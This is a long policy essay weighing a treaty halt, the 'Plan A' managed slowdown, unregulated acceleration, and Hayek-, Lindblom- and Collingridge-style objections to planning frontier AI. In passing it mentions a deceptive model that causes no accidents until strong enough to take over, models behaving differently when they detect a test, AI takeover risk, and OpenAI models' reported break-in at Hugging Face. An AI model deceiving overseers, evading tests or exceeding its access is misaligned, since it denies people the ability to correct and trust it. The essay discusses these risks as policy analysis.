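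The first three stages would not slow anyone down, and delay weakens the treaty. The treaty proposal was written for the models of August 2025, which did not seem able to speed up AI research much just by running. It warned that once models could do so, governments would have to control how people used AI as well as how companies trained it, which would be more intrusive. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. A halt signed now would probably need controls on use, because without them companies would still have capable AI research assistants and a strong reason to use them secretly.

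Scher and colleagues concede several other drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose secrets. AI companies and financial markets would suffer. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and accept that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise chips. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

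### A halt or a managed slowdown

Plan A also begins by stopping all new training, so companies would at first face much the same restrictions as under the treaty. Once inspectors can monitor large training runs, Plan A would let capabilities rise in steps, while the treaty would keep them where they were, for decades if necessary.

Plan A objects that even a well-run halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another dangerous race (quoted by hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*). Eli Lifland puts the chance that an international agreement would dissolve or lose much of its force within five years at roughly 35% to 40%, with a wide margin of error. If that risk stayed constant, an agreement would have about a 40% chance of lasting ten years and a 5% to 8% chance of lasting thirty. The ten-year figure is a problem for Plan A too, but Lifland suspects that a halt would be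 more fragile than Plan A because better AI could help hold an agreement together.

Plan A also relies on increasingly capable models to speed up alignment research, but prohibitionists doubt that they would help much. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Zvi quotes, expects people and AI models working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably to abandon modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. Scher and colleagues argue that early models may be too weak to solve the problem, and that models strong enough to solve it may already be too dangerous to trust. The mathematical advances of 2026 do not show that AI can solve alignment, because a computer can check a proof but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model is trustworthy.

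They can also argue that Plan A would make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. The stock of chips would keep growing, and researchers would learn more about the software techniques that the agreement forbids. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a defector could apply all those techniques at once and have superintelligence within a week. Each year, more companies and countries would be able to do this, and each might act first for fear of the others. The planned destruction of data centres would have to work when the danger was greatest.

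A halt could leave less to destroy if it included dismantling the factories that make advanced chips and the machines that equip them, as several people proposed in the online discussion of Plan A. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. They decided against dismantling the factories because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. One participant in the discussion also warned that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be a much greater advantage if the world had given up its other chips.

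Each side describes conditions under which the other's approach would be better. According to the passage hardlyworking1 quotes, people should prefer a halt if they expect the agreement to be stable and think more capable models would either add little to safety or create more danger than they help prevent. A critic of Plan A in the online discussion said it makes sense only if government turns out to be surprisingly good. Scher and colleagues allow that automating alignment research might work if companies had a real plan and were far more cautious than they are today. Soares called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, and thinks attempting it could produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

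The gap between prohibition and Plan A is narrower than the names suggest. Plan A says the best version of a halt would stop development for several years and then resume it with a careful plan. Lifland could support a halt of at least three to five years followed by slower progress than Plan A allows. The remaining dispute is over whether models close to the best human experts would be safe and useful enough to help finish the work.

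### Would a ban be easier to sustain?

Prohibition faces the same competitive pressure as pacing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped as well but nobody restrained other countries, the next competitor would probably arrive in a couple of years. A ban on superintelligence also has to succeed completely, because by the prohibitionists' own reasoning, one exception could be fatal. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea joined and then left.

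In some ways a ban would be easier to maintain than a managed pace. An illegal training run is a clearer violation than a flawed safety assessment, so a government would find it harder to excuse. Rivals would not have to negotiate every increase in the limit. Companies would also have less reason to keep large research teams and data centres that they could quickly switch to forbidden work.

However, a ban could make cheating more tempting. A covert project would need only a modest advance to take the lead, because everyone else would have stopped. Members of the agreement would see few new benefits from obeying it, whereas Plan A offers them better models and rising incomes. Patients waiting for cures and companies seeking growth would press governments to relax the ban.

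A halt therefore looks easier to sustain than a managed pace for the first few years, when a clear rule matters most and the benefits forgone are still small. Over several decades it looks harder to sustain, unless governments also dismantle the chip industry or fear of superintelligence stays very strong. This judgement is based on incentives, since no country has yet tried either policy.

### Could lost jobs create the political force?

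Fear of extinction has not yet moved either government to act. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that AI accidents could change this, and that safety work may do harm by preventing the accidents that would alarm the public. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Sterri and Skjelbred object that it is hard to justify letting people come to harm for the sake of an uncertain ban. They add that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fault they can fix, and that a large one might come too late. A deceptive model might cause no accidents until it was strong enough to take over.

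They propose to draw on anger over lost jobs instead. If AI replaced many people quickly, workers in different countries would recognise a common threat. Unions already have members and ways of organising across borders, and small businesses might join them. Together they could demand that governments freeze AI before it took more jobs. The freeze would also protect humanity from superintelligence.

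The speed of job loss matters to this argument because when jobs disappear slowly, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred accept the uncomfortable implication that supporters of a ban might have to encourage rapid automation for a time and oppose measures that soften it, such as job protections and a basic income. Many planners want to prepare these measures.

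Sterri and Skjelbred call the strategy "ethically dubious" but consider it less so than allowing accidents, since society generally lets firms replace workers with machines. They also acknowledge that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, increase the risk of war and make more skilled people willing to misuse AI. Authoritarian or hostile governments would be less likely to agree on a global ban. The strategy would also need one group to promote automation while another organised its victims. If the public discovered the arrangement, the organisers would lose the trust they depended on.

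Dangerous AI may also arrive before the unrest. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors need profits, so companies must sell each generation of AI widely before they can pay for the next. Events in 2026 count against this. AI took over much of the work of building AI, while employment data showed fewer entry-level openings but no general loss of jobs. A company can use a model in its own research long before most employers have reorganised around it.

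Angry workers might not ask for a ban on research. They could settle for a dividend or for rules against replacing staff. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that a ban on using AI would leave companies free to develop stronger models in private. A movement hostile to all AI might also stop alignment research, which could one day justify lifting the ban.

Some signs suggest that support for a halt can grow without mass unemployment. The *Statement on Superintelligence* united Bannon with Nobel laureates and religious leaders while most people still had their jobs. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* argued that recent political momentum favoured a halt much more than Plan A. A halt is also easier to explain to voters than Plan A. But neither the statement nor the momentum shows that voters would accept a fall in the stock market, or foreign inspectors in American data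 centres, to get a halt.

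## The case for acceleration without regulation

Supporters of acceleration reject both a halt and a managed pace. They argue that delay means more deaths and less economic growth, that a country which slows down lets its adversary take the lead, and that people cannot choose the course of technology anyway.

### Lives lost to delay

In his October 2023 essay "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the investor Marc Andreessen argued for accelerating AI because of its benefits. He believes that AI can save lives "if we let it", and that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). He concluded that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He trusts markets to deliver these benefits. According to Fortune's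 summary of his view (2023), free markets lift people out of poverty, while those who run centralised systems have no need to look after individuals.

Later writers have extended the argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect medical cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people now living. The three, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, think the benefits of full automation will probably far outweigh the drawbacks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary human mortality, which superintelligence might cure.

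A critic in Fortune (2023) replied to Andreessen by asking about the lives that AI could end, and doubted that anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. The second point is only a partial answer, because limiting general-purpose models would also delay any cures they might find. Still, it is possible to count both the lives lost to delayed cures and the lives AI could end.

### When a delay breaks even

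Suppose that more capable AI would prevent D deaths a year, and that a policy delays it by T years. The delay then costs D × T lives. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill all N people alive, and that the delay lowers its probability by r. On average the delay saves r × N lives, so it breaks even when

r = (D × T) ÷ N.

The world has about 8.3 billion people, and about 60 million die each year. If AI would prevent 10 million of those deaths each year, a five-year delay would lead to 50 million deaths, or about 0.6% of the world's population. A delay that cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9% would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused. The table gives the reduction needed to offset the deaths from delay, in percentage points, under other assumptions.

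| Deaths AI would prevent each year | 1-year delay | 5-year delay | 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 10 million | 0.12 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 60 million (every death) | 0.7 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

Plan A would delay superintelligence by about ten years. Even if superintelligence would have ended death, the delay would be justified if it reduced the risk of everyone dying by only about 7 percentage points. Eli Lifland estimates that Plan A would improve the chance of avoiding an AI takeover by 47 points compared with a race. A takeover might not kill everyone, but the delay would still be justified if a sixth of the takeovers it prevented would have done so.

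Someone who thinks the danger is tiny will reach the opposite conclusion. If the total chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, no delay can reduce it by more than that, and waiting a year for AI that prevents 10 million deaths leads to more deaths than it avoids. So the disagreement is mainly about how large the risk is and how much of it extra time would remove. Andreessen does not address either question in his argument.

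### What the sum leaves out

The calculation counts deaths rather than years of life lost. Many of the people better medicine would save are old, while a catastrophe would also kill children. Counting years of life therefore favours delay, unless AI can stop ageing.

Bostrom takes that possibility seriously. In the simplest of his models, an average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. Building it would then raise life expectancy so long as the risk of catastrophe was below

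1 − (40 ÷ 1,400) ≈ 97%.

This figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it is little help in deciding whether to wait. In a year's wait, 0.7% of the population would die, and they would lose the same long life as people who die in a catastrophe. Even on these assumptions, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

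Bostrom's more detailed models allow for progress in safety. Under many assumptions, the best course in these models is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and then pause briefly before full deployment. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the recommended timetable, since the old and the sick have the least time to wait. Even this version of the argument from benefit needs some planning, because somebody would have to arrange the pause and make competitors observe it.

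In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people alive today. He stresses in an online note introducing the paper that judging the best timing overall would mean considering other important factors. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and anyone who gives weight to those future lives will accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly a case for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

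Superintelligence might prevent other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, which is a reason not to delay it. If those dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk from AI by another percentage point to offset them. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks combined. He adds that AI could become more dangerous during a delay, for instance if a war broke out or if developers could suddenly use a large stock of accumulated chips.

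The growth lost to a delay can be weighed against the value of safety. If AI raised growth from 2% to 5% a year, a three-year delay would leave incomes about 8% lower in every later year than they would otherwise have been. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a choice between risky AI and a future in which AI is certain to go well but society permanently spends part of its consumption on safety. Even at a risk of about 1%, in line with the low estimate of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption. This comparison overstates the case for delay, because the planner's spending removes all the risk, while a real slowdown would remove only some of it.

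The calculation also pools everyone's lives into one total. A patient with an incurable cancer may want to take the risk while a healthy 20-year-old may not, and AI companies now make that choice for both.

### How slow is a slow path?

Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that a slowdown would give accelerationists more than they now hope for. Speaking for himself and not for the AI Futures Project, he expects Plan A to produce triple-digit annual growth in the 2030s, where the economist Tyler Cowen might hope for double digits. He offers a cure for cancer by 2035, where Andreessen might want one by 2050. He fears an uncontrolled explosion of technology in 2033, but thinks people can avoid it and still live through the fastest progress in history.

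Alexander shares much of the accelerationists' outlook. He says that preventing technological progress has historically been "one of the worst possible bets", since slowing it even slightly leads to avoidable poverty and death. He makes an exception for AI because of how powerful he expects it to be. He concedes that he is wrong about everything if AI only produces a few impressive innovations in the 2040s.

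His comparison shows that a slowdown need not mean stagnation, but delay can still do harm. If AI under a slowdown could cure cancer by 2035, faster AI might cure it by 2032, and people who died of cancer in between would have died because of the delay. Whether the delay is worth those deaths depends on how much it improves safety.

### Losing the lead to a rival

Delaying AI development might not improve safety if a less careful rival used the time to pull ahead. The Trump administration put this argument from rivalry at the centre of federal policy in July 2025 with an AI Action Plan entitled "Winning the Race". Tran (2025) objects in *The Age of AI Anxiety* that the plan focuses on beating rivals rather than governing the technology.

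House Speaker Mike Johnson argued against a moratorium on AI in September 2026, a few days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. He said a moratorium would mean that "we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for the security of every American family (Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying that if China were to pull away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)).

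Bessent also sees the lead as a source of bargaining power. He told the Economic Club of New York in June that China is willing to discuss AI because the United States is ahead, according to a news report on the website of the Office of Senator Banks (2026). On this view, American speed makes an agreement more likely. But the bargaining power is useful only if the United States is willing at some point to show restraint in return for Chinese restraint.

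Johnson and Bessent both say that AI companies can slow down on their own. "They can slow down any time they want to," Bessent said of the labs, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026). Johnson thinks companies can regulate themselves and that Congress knows less about the technology than they do. David Sacks, the former White House chief adviser on AI, also wants the labs to pace themselves without the government, according to *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026).

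This position is hard to reconcile with the fear of losing ground to China. If the leading American companies slowed down voluntarily, China would gain as much ground as if Congress had ordered them to. Self-regulation also leaves each company exposed to domestic rivals, which a law binding all of them would prevent. Connor Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. Investors add to the pressure not to slow down, and AI stocks fell in the week after the companies' leaders called for restraint.

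The two officials still want companies to bear some responsibility. Bessent refuses to give AI labs a "liability shield" and holds OpenAI's management responsible for its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He also accused the labs of wanting to pass their liability to the government, though the law Amodei has since proposed would leave them liable for carelessness. Liability can discourage carelessness without any official deciding how fast companies develop AI. However, courts usually award damages after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that some of its own researchers fear.

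The argument from rivalry is strongest against a long halt by one country. It is much weaker against rules that take little time to follow, such as audits and incident reports, and Johnson himself supports independent auditors and more transparency. It also does not apply to a slowdown that China joins and others can verify. House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, a Democrat, wants Congress to take decisive action to slow development.

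Talk of winning may also make Chinese restraint less likely. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see the American debate as an argument over how best to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to do so while it keeps going, and American accelerationists say much the same about China.

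### Is the course of technology already fixed?

Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize take a more sweeping position, a strong form of technological determinism. In this view, technology develops largely according to its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices do. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

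Their first evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted papers describing nearly the same telephone on the same day in February 1876. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found a civilisation that had developed apart from theirs for more than 10,000 years, yet also had irrigation, currency, street grids and a state bureaucracy. Mechanize's founders infer that inventions follow soon after their prerequisites, regardless of who makes them.

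They then consider technologies that people did restrain. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do nearly the same job. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country much advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. They think nuclear weapons are a better guide to AI, because many countries built these uniquely powerful weapons despite efforts to stop their spread. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery also failed, and American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

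AI that replaces workers would bring quick and very large profits. The founders of Mechanize argue that a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that full automation is inevitable, and that people can only hasten it or wait for others to do so.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people have often steered technology or left it unused. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, although handcarts would have helped their porters. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, as it now does. Drago also objects that determinism cannot be disproved, because if a society leaves a technology unbuilt, a determinist can always say that its advantages must not have been decisive.

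Some of these cases are weaker evidence than others. Nobody knows whether the Aztecs rejected the cart because they foresaw some harm, so the example shows only that useful inventions can go unused for centuries. With renewable energy, governments sped up a substitute, which is easier than holding back something profitable. Germany is a clearer example of restraint, because it closed its last nuclear plants in 2023, soon after an energy crisis had made electricity very expensive. Human cloning also remains unused, even though some people would pay a great deal for it. Going ahead had real benefits in both cases, but none of these technologies promised as much money or power as AI does.

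Mechanize's case is therefore fairly persuasive against a permanent ban, which would have to hold in every country for as long as AI remained profitable, but much less persuasive against planning. Its founders concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", and most planners ask for no more than that. The founders also calculate that the computing power needed for GPT-4 became available in about 2020, two years before OpenAI trained the model. If models appear soon after the chips that make them possible, governments that control the supply of chips have considerable influence over when the models appear.

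Determinism also assumes that humanity will remain as poorly coordinated as it is now. Jan Kulveit objects that the ability of large groups to act deliberately can change, and that a better coordinated civilisation could choose which technologies to develop.

### Undesirable or impossible?

Opponents of planning often alternate between saying that it would do harm and saying that it cannot work. These claims are in tension, because a plan can cause deaths through delay only if it actually delays AI. Andreessen's argument therefore requires that people can slow AI down. If they cannot, a plan might waste officials' time, but it would not delay medical advances such as a cure for cancer.

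Even if an outcome is inevitable, it doesn't follow that it is good or that anyone should hasten it. The essay *The inevitability fetish* gives the example of death, which nobody can avoid but most people still try to postpone. *Water Above the Ocean*, another response to Mechanize, broadly accepts technological determinism. It notes, however, that Mechanize argues at length that technology determines how societies turn out but spends only a paragraph and a half, with no evidence, on the claim that full automation will turn out well.

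Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If their work can bring automation forward, other people's work can presumably delay it, so the timing is open to choice. That timing matters a great deal if researchers need the extra time to learn how to control advanced AI. Martin finds a "collective fatalism" in the AI industry, where people assume somebody will eventually invent whatever is possible. He thinks this is why the industry's leaders ask for pacing rather than an indefinite pause. These leaders share Mechanize's premise but want to move more slowly so that safeguards are in place before the technology arrives.

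The difficulty of planning could make it undesirable in one way. If a slowdown bound only careful developers, careless ones would reach dangerous capabilities first, and the world might be worse off than with no plan. This is a serious objection, but it depends on who would comply and how soon others would catch up, which a general theory about the history of invention cannot settle.

### Policy that speaks of winning

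No major government follows a policy of pure acceleration. The United States comes closest in its rhetoric, and Trump's allies have tried to remove existing constraints. A proposal in his "Big Beautiful Bill" of 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but it failed at the last minute, as Tran recounts. Yet the administration restricts sales of advanced chips to China, arranges tests of frontier models before release and has made Anthropic suspend two of its models. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that it also plans to propose to Beijing the AI warning system that Bessent announced.

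Some of these measures fit the argument from rivalry better than the argument from benefit. Export controls slow China down, but they also reduce American chipmakers' sales and keep useful technology from Chinese patients and scientists. Anyone who believes, as Andreessen does, that every slowdown causes deaths would have to count those losses too. Officials accept them because they care more about which country leads than about how fast AI advances worldwide.

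Trump rejects a planned slowdown and new rules, but he keeps the option of intervening when he chooses. In a September post attacking Amodei, he wrote that the United States already has "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Such discretion can be harder for a company to prepare for than a law, because the company cannot know in advance which model the government will decide to stop.

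## Whether planners could know enough and be trusted with the power

Even if every company and government stopped competing and agreed to slow down together, planners would still have to decide how fast AI should advance, which uses to allow and how to share the gains. They might decide badly because they knew too little or used their power for their own ends.

### Knowledge that no planner has

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument about what planners can know in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that running an economy would be a matter of pure logic for anyone who had all the relevant facts, but that those facts are scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which vessels will sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts may be true only briefly, and they are lost when officials compile statistics, which lump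 together things that differ in place or quality. A central authority therefore has to leave many decisions to "the man on the spot".

The people on the spot also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and they learn it from prices. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them need to know the cause.

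Hayek accepted some planning. He wrote that the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should plan separately. He also conceded that well-chosen experts may command the best scientific knowledge, though somebody still has to choose them. Both points limit what his argument implies about AI. How much computation a training run needs and whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test are technical questions, and a few thousand specialists have most of the existing knowledge about them. How a particular hospital should use the model depends much more on the local knowledge Hayek had in mind. A plan that deals only with frontier training is therefore less exposed to his objection than Plan A, which also rations robots and confines the fastest-growing industries to special zones.

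Prices also leave out some knowledge. The price of a model covers the company's chips and staff, but not the risk that the model will harm people who never bought it. Competition cannot correct this, because nobody in the market pays for that risk. A planner who tries to correct it has to estimate the risk without a price as a guide.

AI may weaken the objection that planners know too little only by strengthening the objection that they can't be trusted with the power. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have changed the terms of Hayek's argument about knowledge, and Robson and Tosi ask whether it might give policymakers the computing power to plan. More computing power helps only with facts that reach the computer, and the factory manager may never write down that one of her mechanics would be better at another job. But if most firms and households come to consult AI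 all day, much of this knowledge will pass through data centres in plain words. A government that read those conversations would know more than any planner in history, and would also have an extraordinary means of controlling people.

### Small steps

In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) argued that officials facing complicated questions consider only small changes to existing policy, and that they are right to, because nobody can carry out a comprehensive analysis. He gave the example of an official in charge of policy on inflation. For a comprehensive analysis, the official would have to list every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one is worth how much of another. He would then have to compare every possible policy, including abolishing all prices and abolishing all controls.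 Instead, he could aim only to keep prices level, consider a few measures close to the existing ones and adjust them as he saw the results. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judged that this critique of comprehensive planning has held up well.

Small steps also have a political advantage. According to the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, officials using Lindblom's method choose aims and policies together, so people don't have to settle their deepest disagreements first. The AI employees who signed the July statement disagreed about whether a slowdown would be wise, but they could all support preparing for one.

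Lindblom's method depends on mistakes being noticeable early and doing limited damage. Mistakes with frontier AI may not meet either condition. If a legislature needs a year to notice a problem and change a rule, and new models arrive every six months, two generations of models appear before each correction. If models arrive every two months, six generations appear. No one could correct a policy after an AI takeover. The method suits the use of AI in schools and offices much better than it suits recursive self-improvement.

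### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily steer a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know the harm, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become expensive and slow.

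Opponents of early rules rely on the first half of this dilemma. *Radical Optionality* explains the appeal of their view by comparing calls to regulate speculative AI risks with past calls to regulate nuclear energy. Those arguably kept nuclear energy too expensive to replace dirtier fuels and so caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Planners rely on the second half. If governments wait for certainty, they will face companies worth trillions of dollars and customers who cannot work without the product.

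But rules, like technologies, become hard to change once they are established. A licensing agency acquires staff who want to keep their jobs, and companies that hold scarce permits have reason to oppose issuing more. So although a government that waits may be stuck with a bad technology, acting early may leave it stuck with a bad rule.

Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can easily reverse. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, trace this advice partly to Lindblom. Collingridge wanted societies to keep several options open, and he distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He also thought competition could narrow the options, because rivals put their effort into perfecting the same design.

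Frontier data centres have every feature he distrusted, as would the monitored centres that Plan A would build in Canada and Mongolia. A duty to report incidents does much better on his test, since a legislature can easily repeal it. A one-year waiting period also does fairly well, provided the government would actually let it lapse. Publishing a model's weights does worst, because nobody can recall the copies.

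History suggests that the dilemma is real but often manageable. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that governments have done well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of factory emitted a known pollutant. They have also done well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where a few competent organisations could build in several layers of protection. They have struggled with newly discovered kinds of harm, with harms that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. AI is difficult in all three respects, but its training takes place at a few large sites, which makes that stage more like nuclear power.

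The history of nuclear power offers evidence for both sides. The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterward, and a projected 4,000 more will die early from cancer. Air pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Precaution has kept nuclear accidents rare, but wherever excessive caution kept coal plants running, it caused more deaths than it prevented.

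### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for gradual adjustment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish inventing a method from building useful products and from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is slow, especially where errors are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

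They therefore favour resilience, meaning the ability to absorb shocks and recover, over keeping powerful AI in a few hands. Their reasoning is close to Hayek's. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a user selling shoes from one stealing passwords, so email filters and banks are often better placed than the model to stop fraud. They want governments to collect better evidence, require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. They oppose drastic measures designed for superintelligence, such as strict limits on who may develop AI, because these would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

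Later in 2025 they wrote a joint article with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of the AI Futures Project about where the two camps agree. All five accepted that alignment is unsolved, that audits and transparency are useful, and that governments need more capacity to follow what AI companies are doing. They also agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if a much stronger form of it arrived within a few years, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. Their disagreement is narrower than the two camps' best-known titles imply, and concerns how likely such a rapid jump is and how much to sacrifice beforehand to prevent it.

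The evidence from 2026 supports their account of adoption more than the idea that AI will therefore leave time to adjust, since AI companies adopt new models far sooner than other employers do. Resilience also offers little protection against a disaster that nobody survives. The journalist Timothy Lee, whom Zvi quotes, sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like himself who do not. Zvi accepts that anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A.

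### Is Plan A central planning?

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind raised many of these objections to Plan A in July 2026. The AI Futures Project replied to his nine points in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* and accused him of misrepresenting the proposal. Two days later it softened the reply and withdrew two of the accusations.

Krier dislikes any detailed plan for something as broad as AI and the economy. He argues that governments usually write strategies that leave them room to change course, whereas Plan A "ends up looking like the worst versions of dirigiste [state-directed] central planning". He describes a world in which "a cadre of elites decides which research directions are permissible", limits the world's compute and robots, and creates artificial scarcity that generates income for the state.

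The AI Futures Project answered that Plan A has no central planner. Private companies would still develop AI, and more companies in more countries would work at the frontier. American and Chinese regulators would ban only the most dangerous research, and everyone could inspect the evidence. One of the reply's writers added in the discussion below it that Plan A uses tradeable permits wherever possible, which he considers the most libertarian way to regulate.

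Permits meet part of Hayek's objection. Suppose a government allows 100 new robot factories a year and auctions the permits. A company that expects to earn $50 million from a permit will outbid one that expects $10 million, and officials don't need to know either figure. The auction price also shows how much companies would pay for one more factory, and so indicates what the limit costs. But the price doesn't measure how much danger the 101st factory would add, so officials still have to judge that themselves.

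The reply therefore refutes the charge that one authority would run the economy, but it does not show that regulators would know where to set the limits. Publishing the evidence behind a ban helps outsiders find errors in it, but cannot reveal the discoveries that researchers would have made without the ban. The writer who defended the permits also conceded that Plan A involves governments more than the present system does, and that this is a downside if they are likely to act badly.

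### Whose trial and error?

Krier also argues that Plan A leaves too little room for "the effective but uncomfortable trial-and-effort that real life requires". He would let societies muddle through, with precautions for a narrow set of risks such as biosecurity threats. He says that people learn about a technology by developing it, and that the world would be far worse off if it had paused AI development at GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

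The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A would allow more experimentation than a race. Companies and regulators would have ten more years to test methods before superintelligence, while a race might leave them a few months. It added that development would continue past low levels of capability, until models were about as capable as people could safely control.

This deals with the GPT-2 example, and it is a good answer on alignment research, since researchers learn nothing from an experiment if the next model arrives before anyone has studied the results. But the two sides mean different things by trial and error. The AI Futures Project would make one very large policy change so that AI can advance in small steps, while Krier wants policy to change in small steps, even if AI does not. A reader commenting on the reply made a similar point, that compulsory transparency may help policymakers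 experiment later but is itself "a very big upfront change". Another reader doubted that companies and governments would accept so much openness, and the project's writer answered that Plan A could work with weaker transparency rules, which makes the proposal more adjustable than the scenario suggests.

Whichever side is right, stopping at the most capable level of AI that people can control would still require someone to know where that level is. Nobody can find it by ordinary trial and error, because people might not be able to recover from the first clear error.

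Krier also objects that companies forced to publish their methods will have less reason to look for new ones. The AI Futures Project agrees but calls this "a feature, not a bug", because it wants fewer new algorithms for covert projects to copy. That is a good answer only for people who already fear superintelligence more than they value faster progress, and for Krier it confirms the drawback he described.

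### Giving the state new powers

Krier thinks that many people in the West underestimate authoritarianism. In his view, the machinery of the state has enabled more of history's horrors than commerce has, and Plan A would give governments "the very structures needed for deep repression and control". Taking power from the companies does not solve the problem if the state gains that power instead. The plan's inspections are meant to catch cheats and would not stop a government from misusing what it saw.

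The AI Futures Project answered that the US government already has most of this power. It can use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, or block a model's release with export controls. Under Plan A, foreign governments and the public would see much of what only the US government can see now, so a president would find it harder to have a model secretly trained to serve him. This is the strongest part of the reply. The claim that the government already has most of this power is less convincing. As another reader noted, a president who seizes control of a company today loses political support and may lose in court. Permanent monitoring equipment in every large data centre would make later abuses easier.

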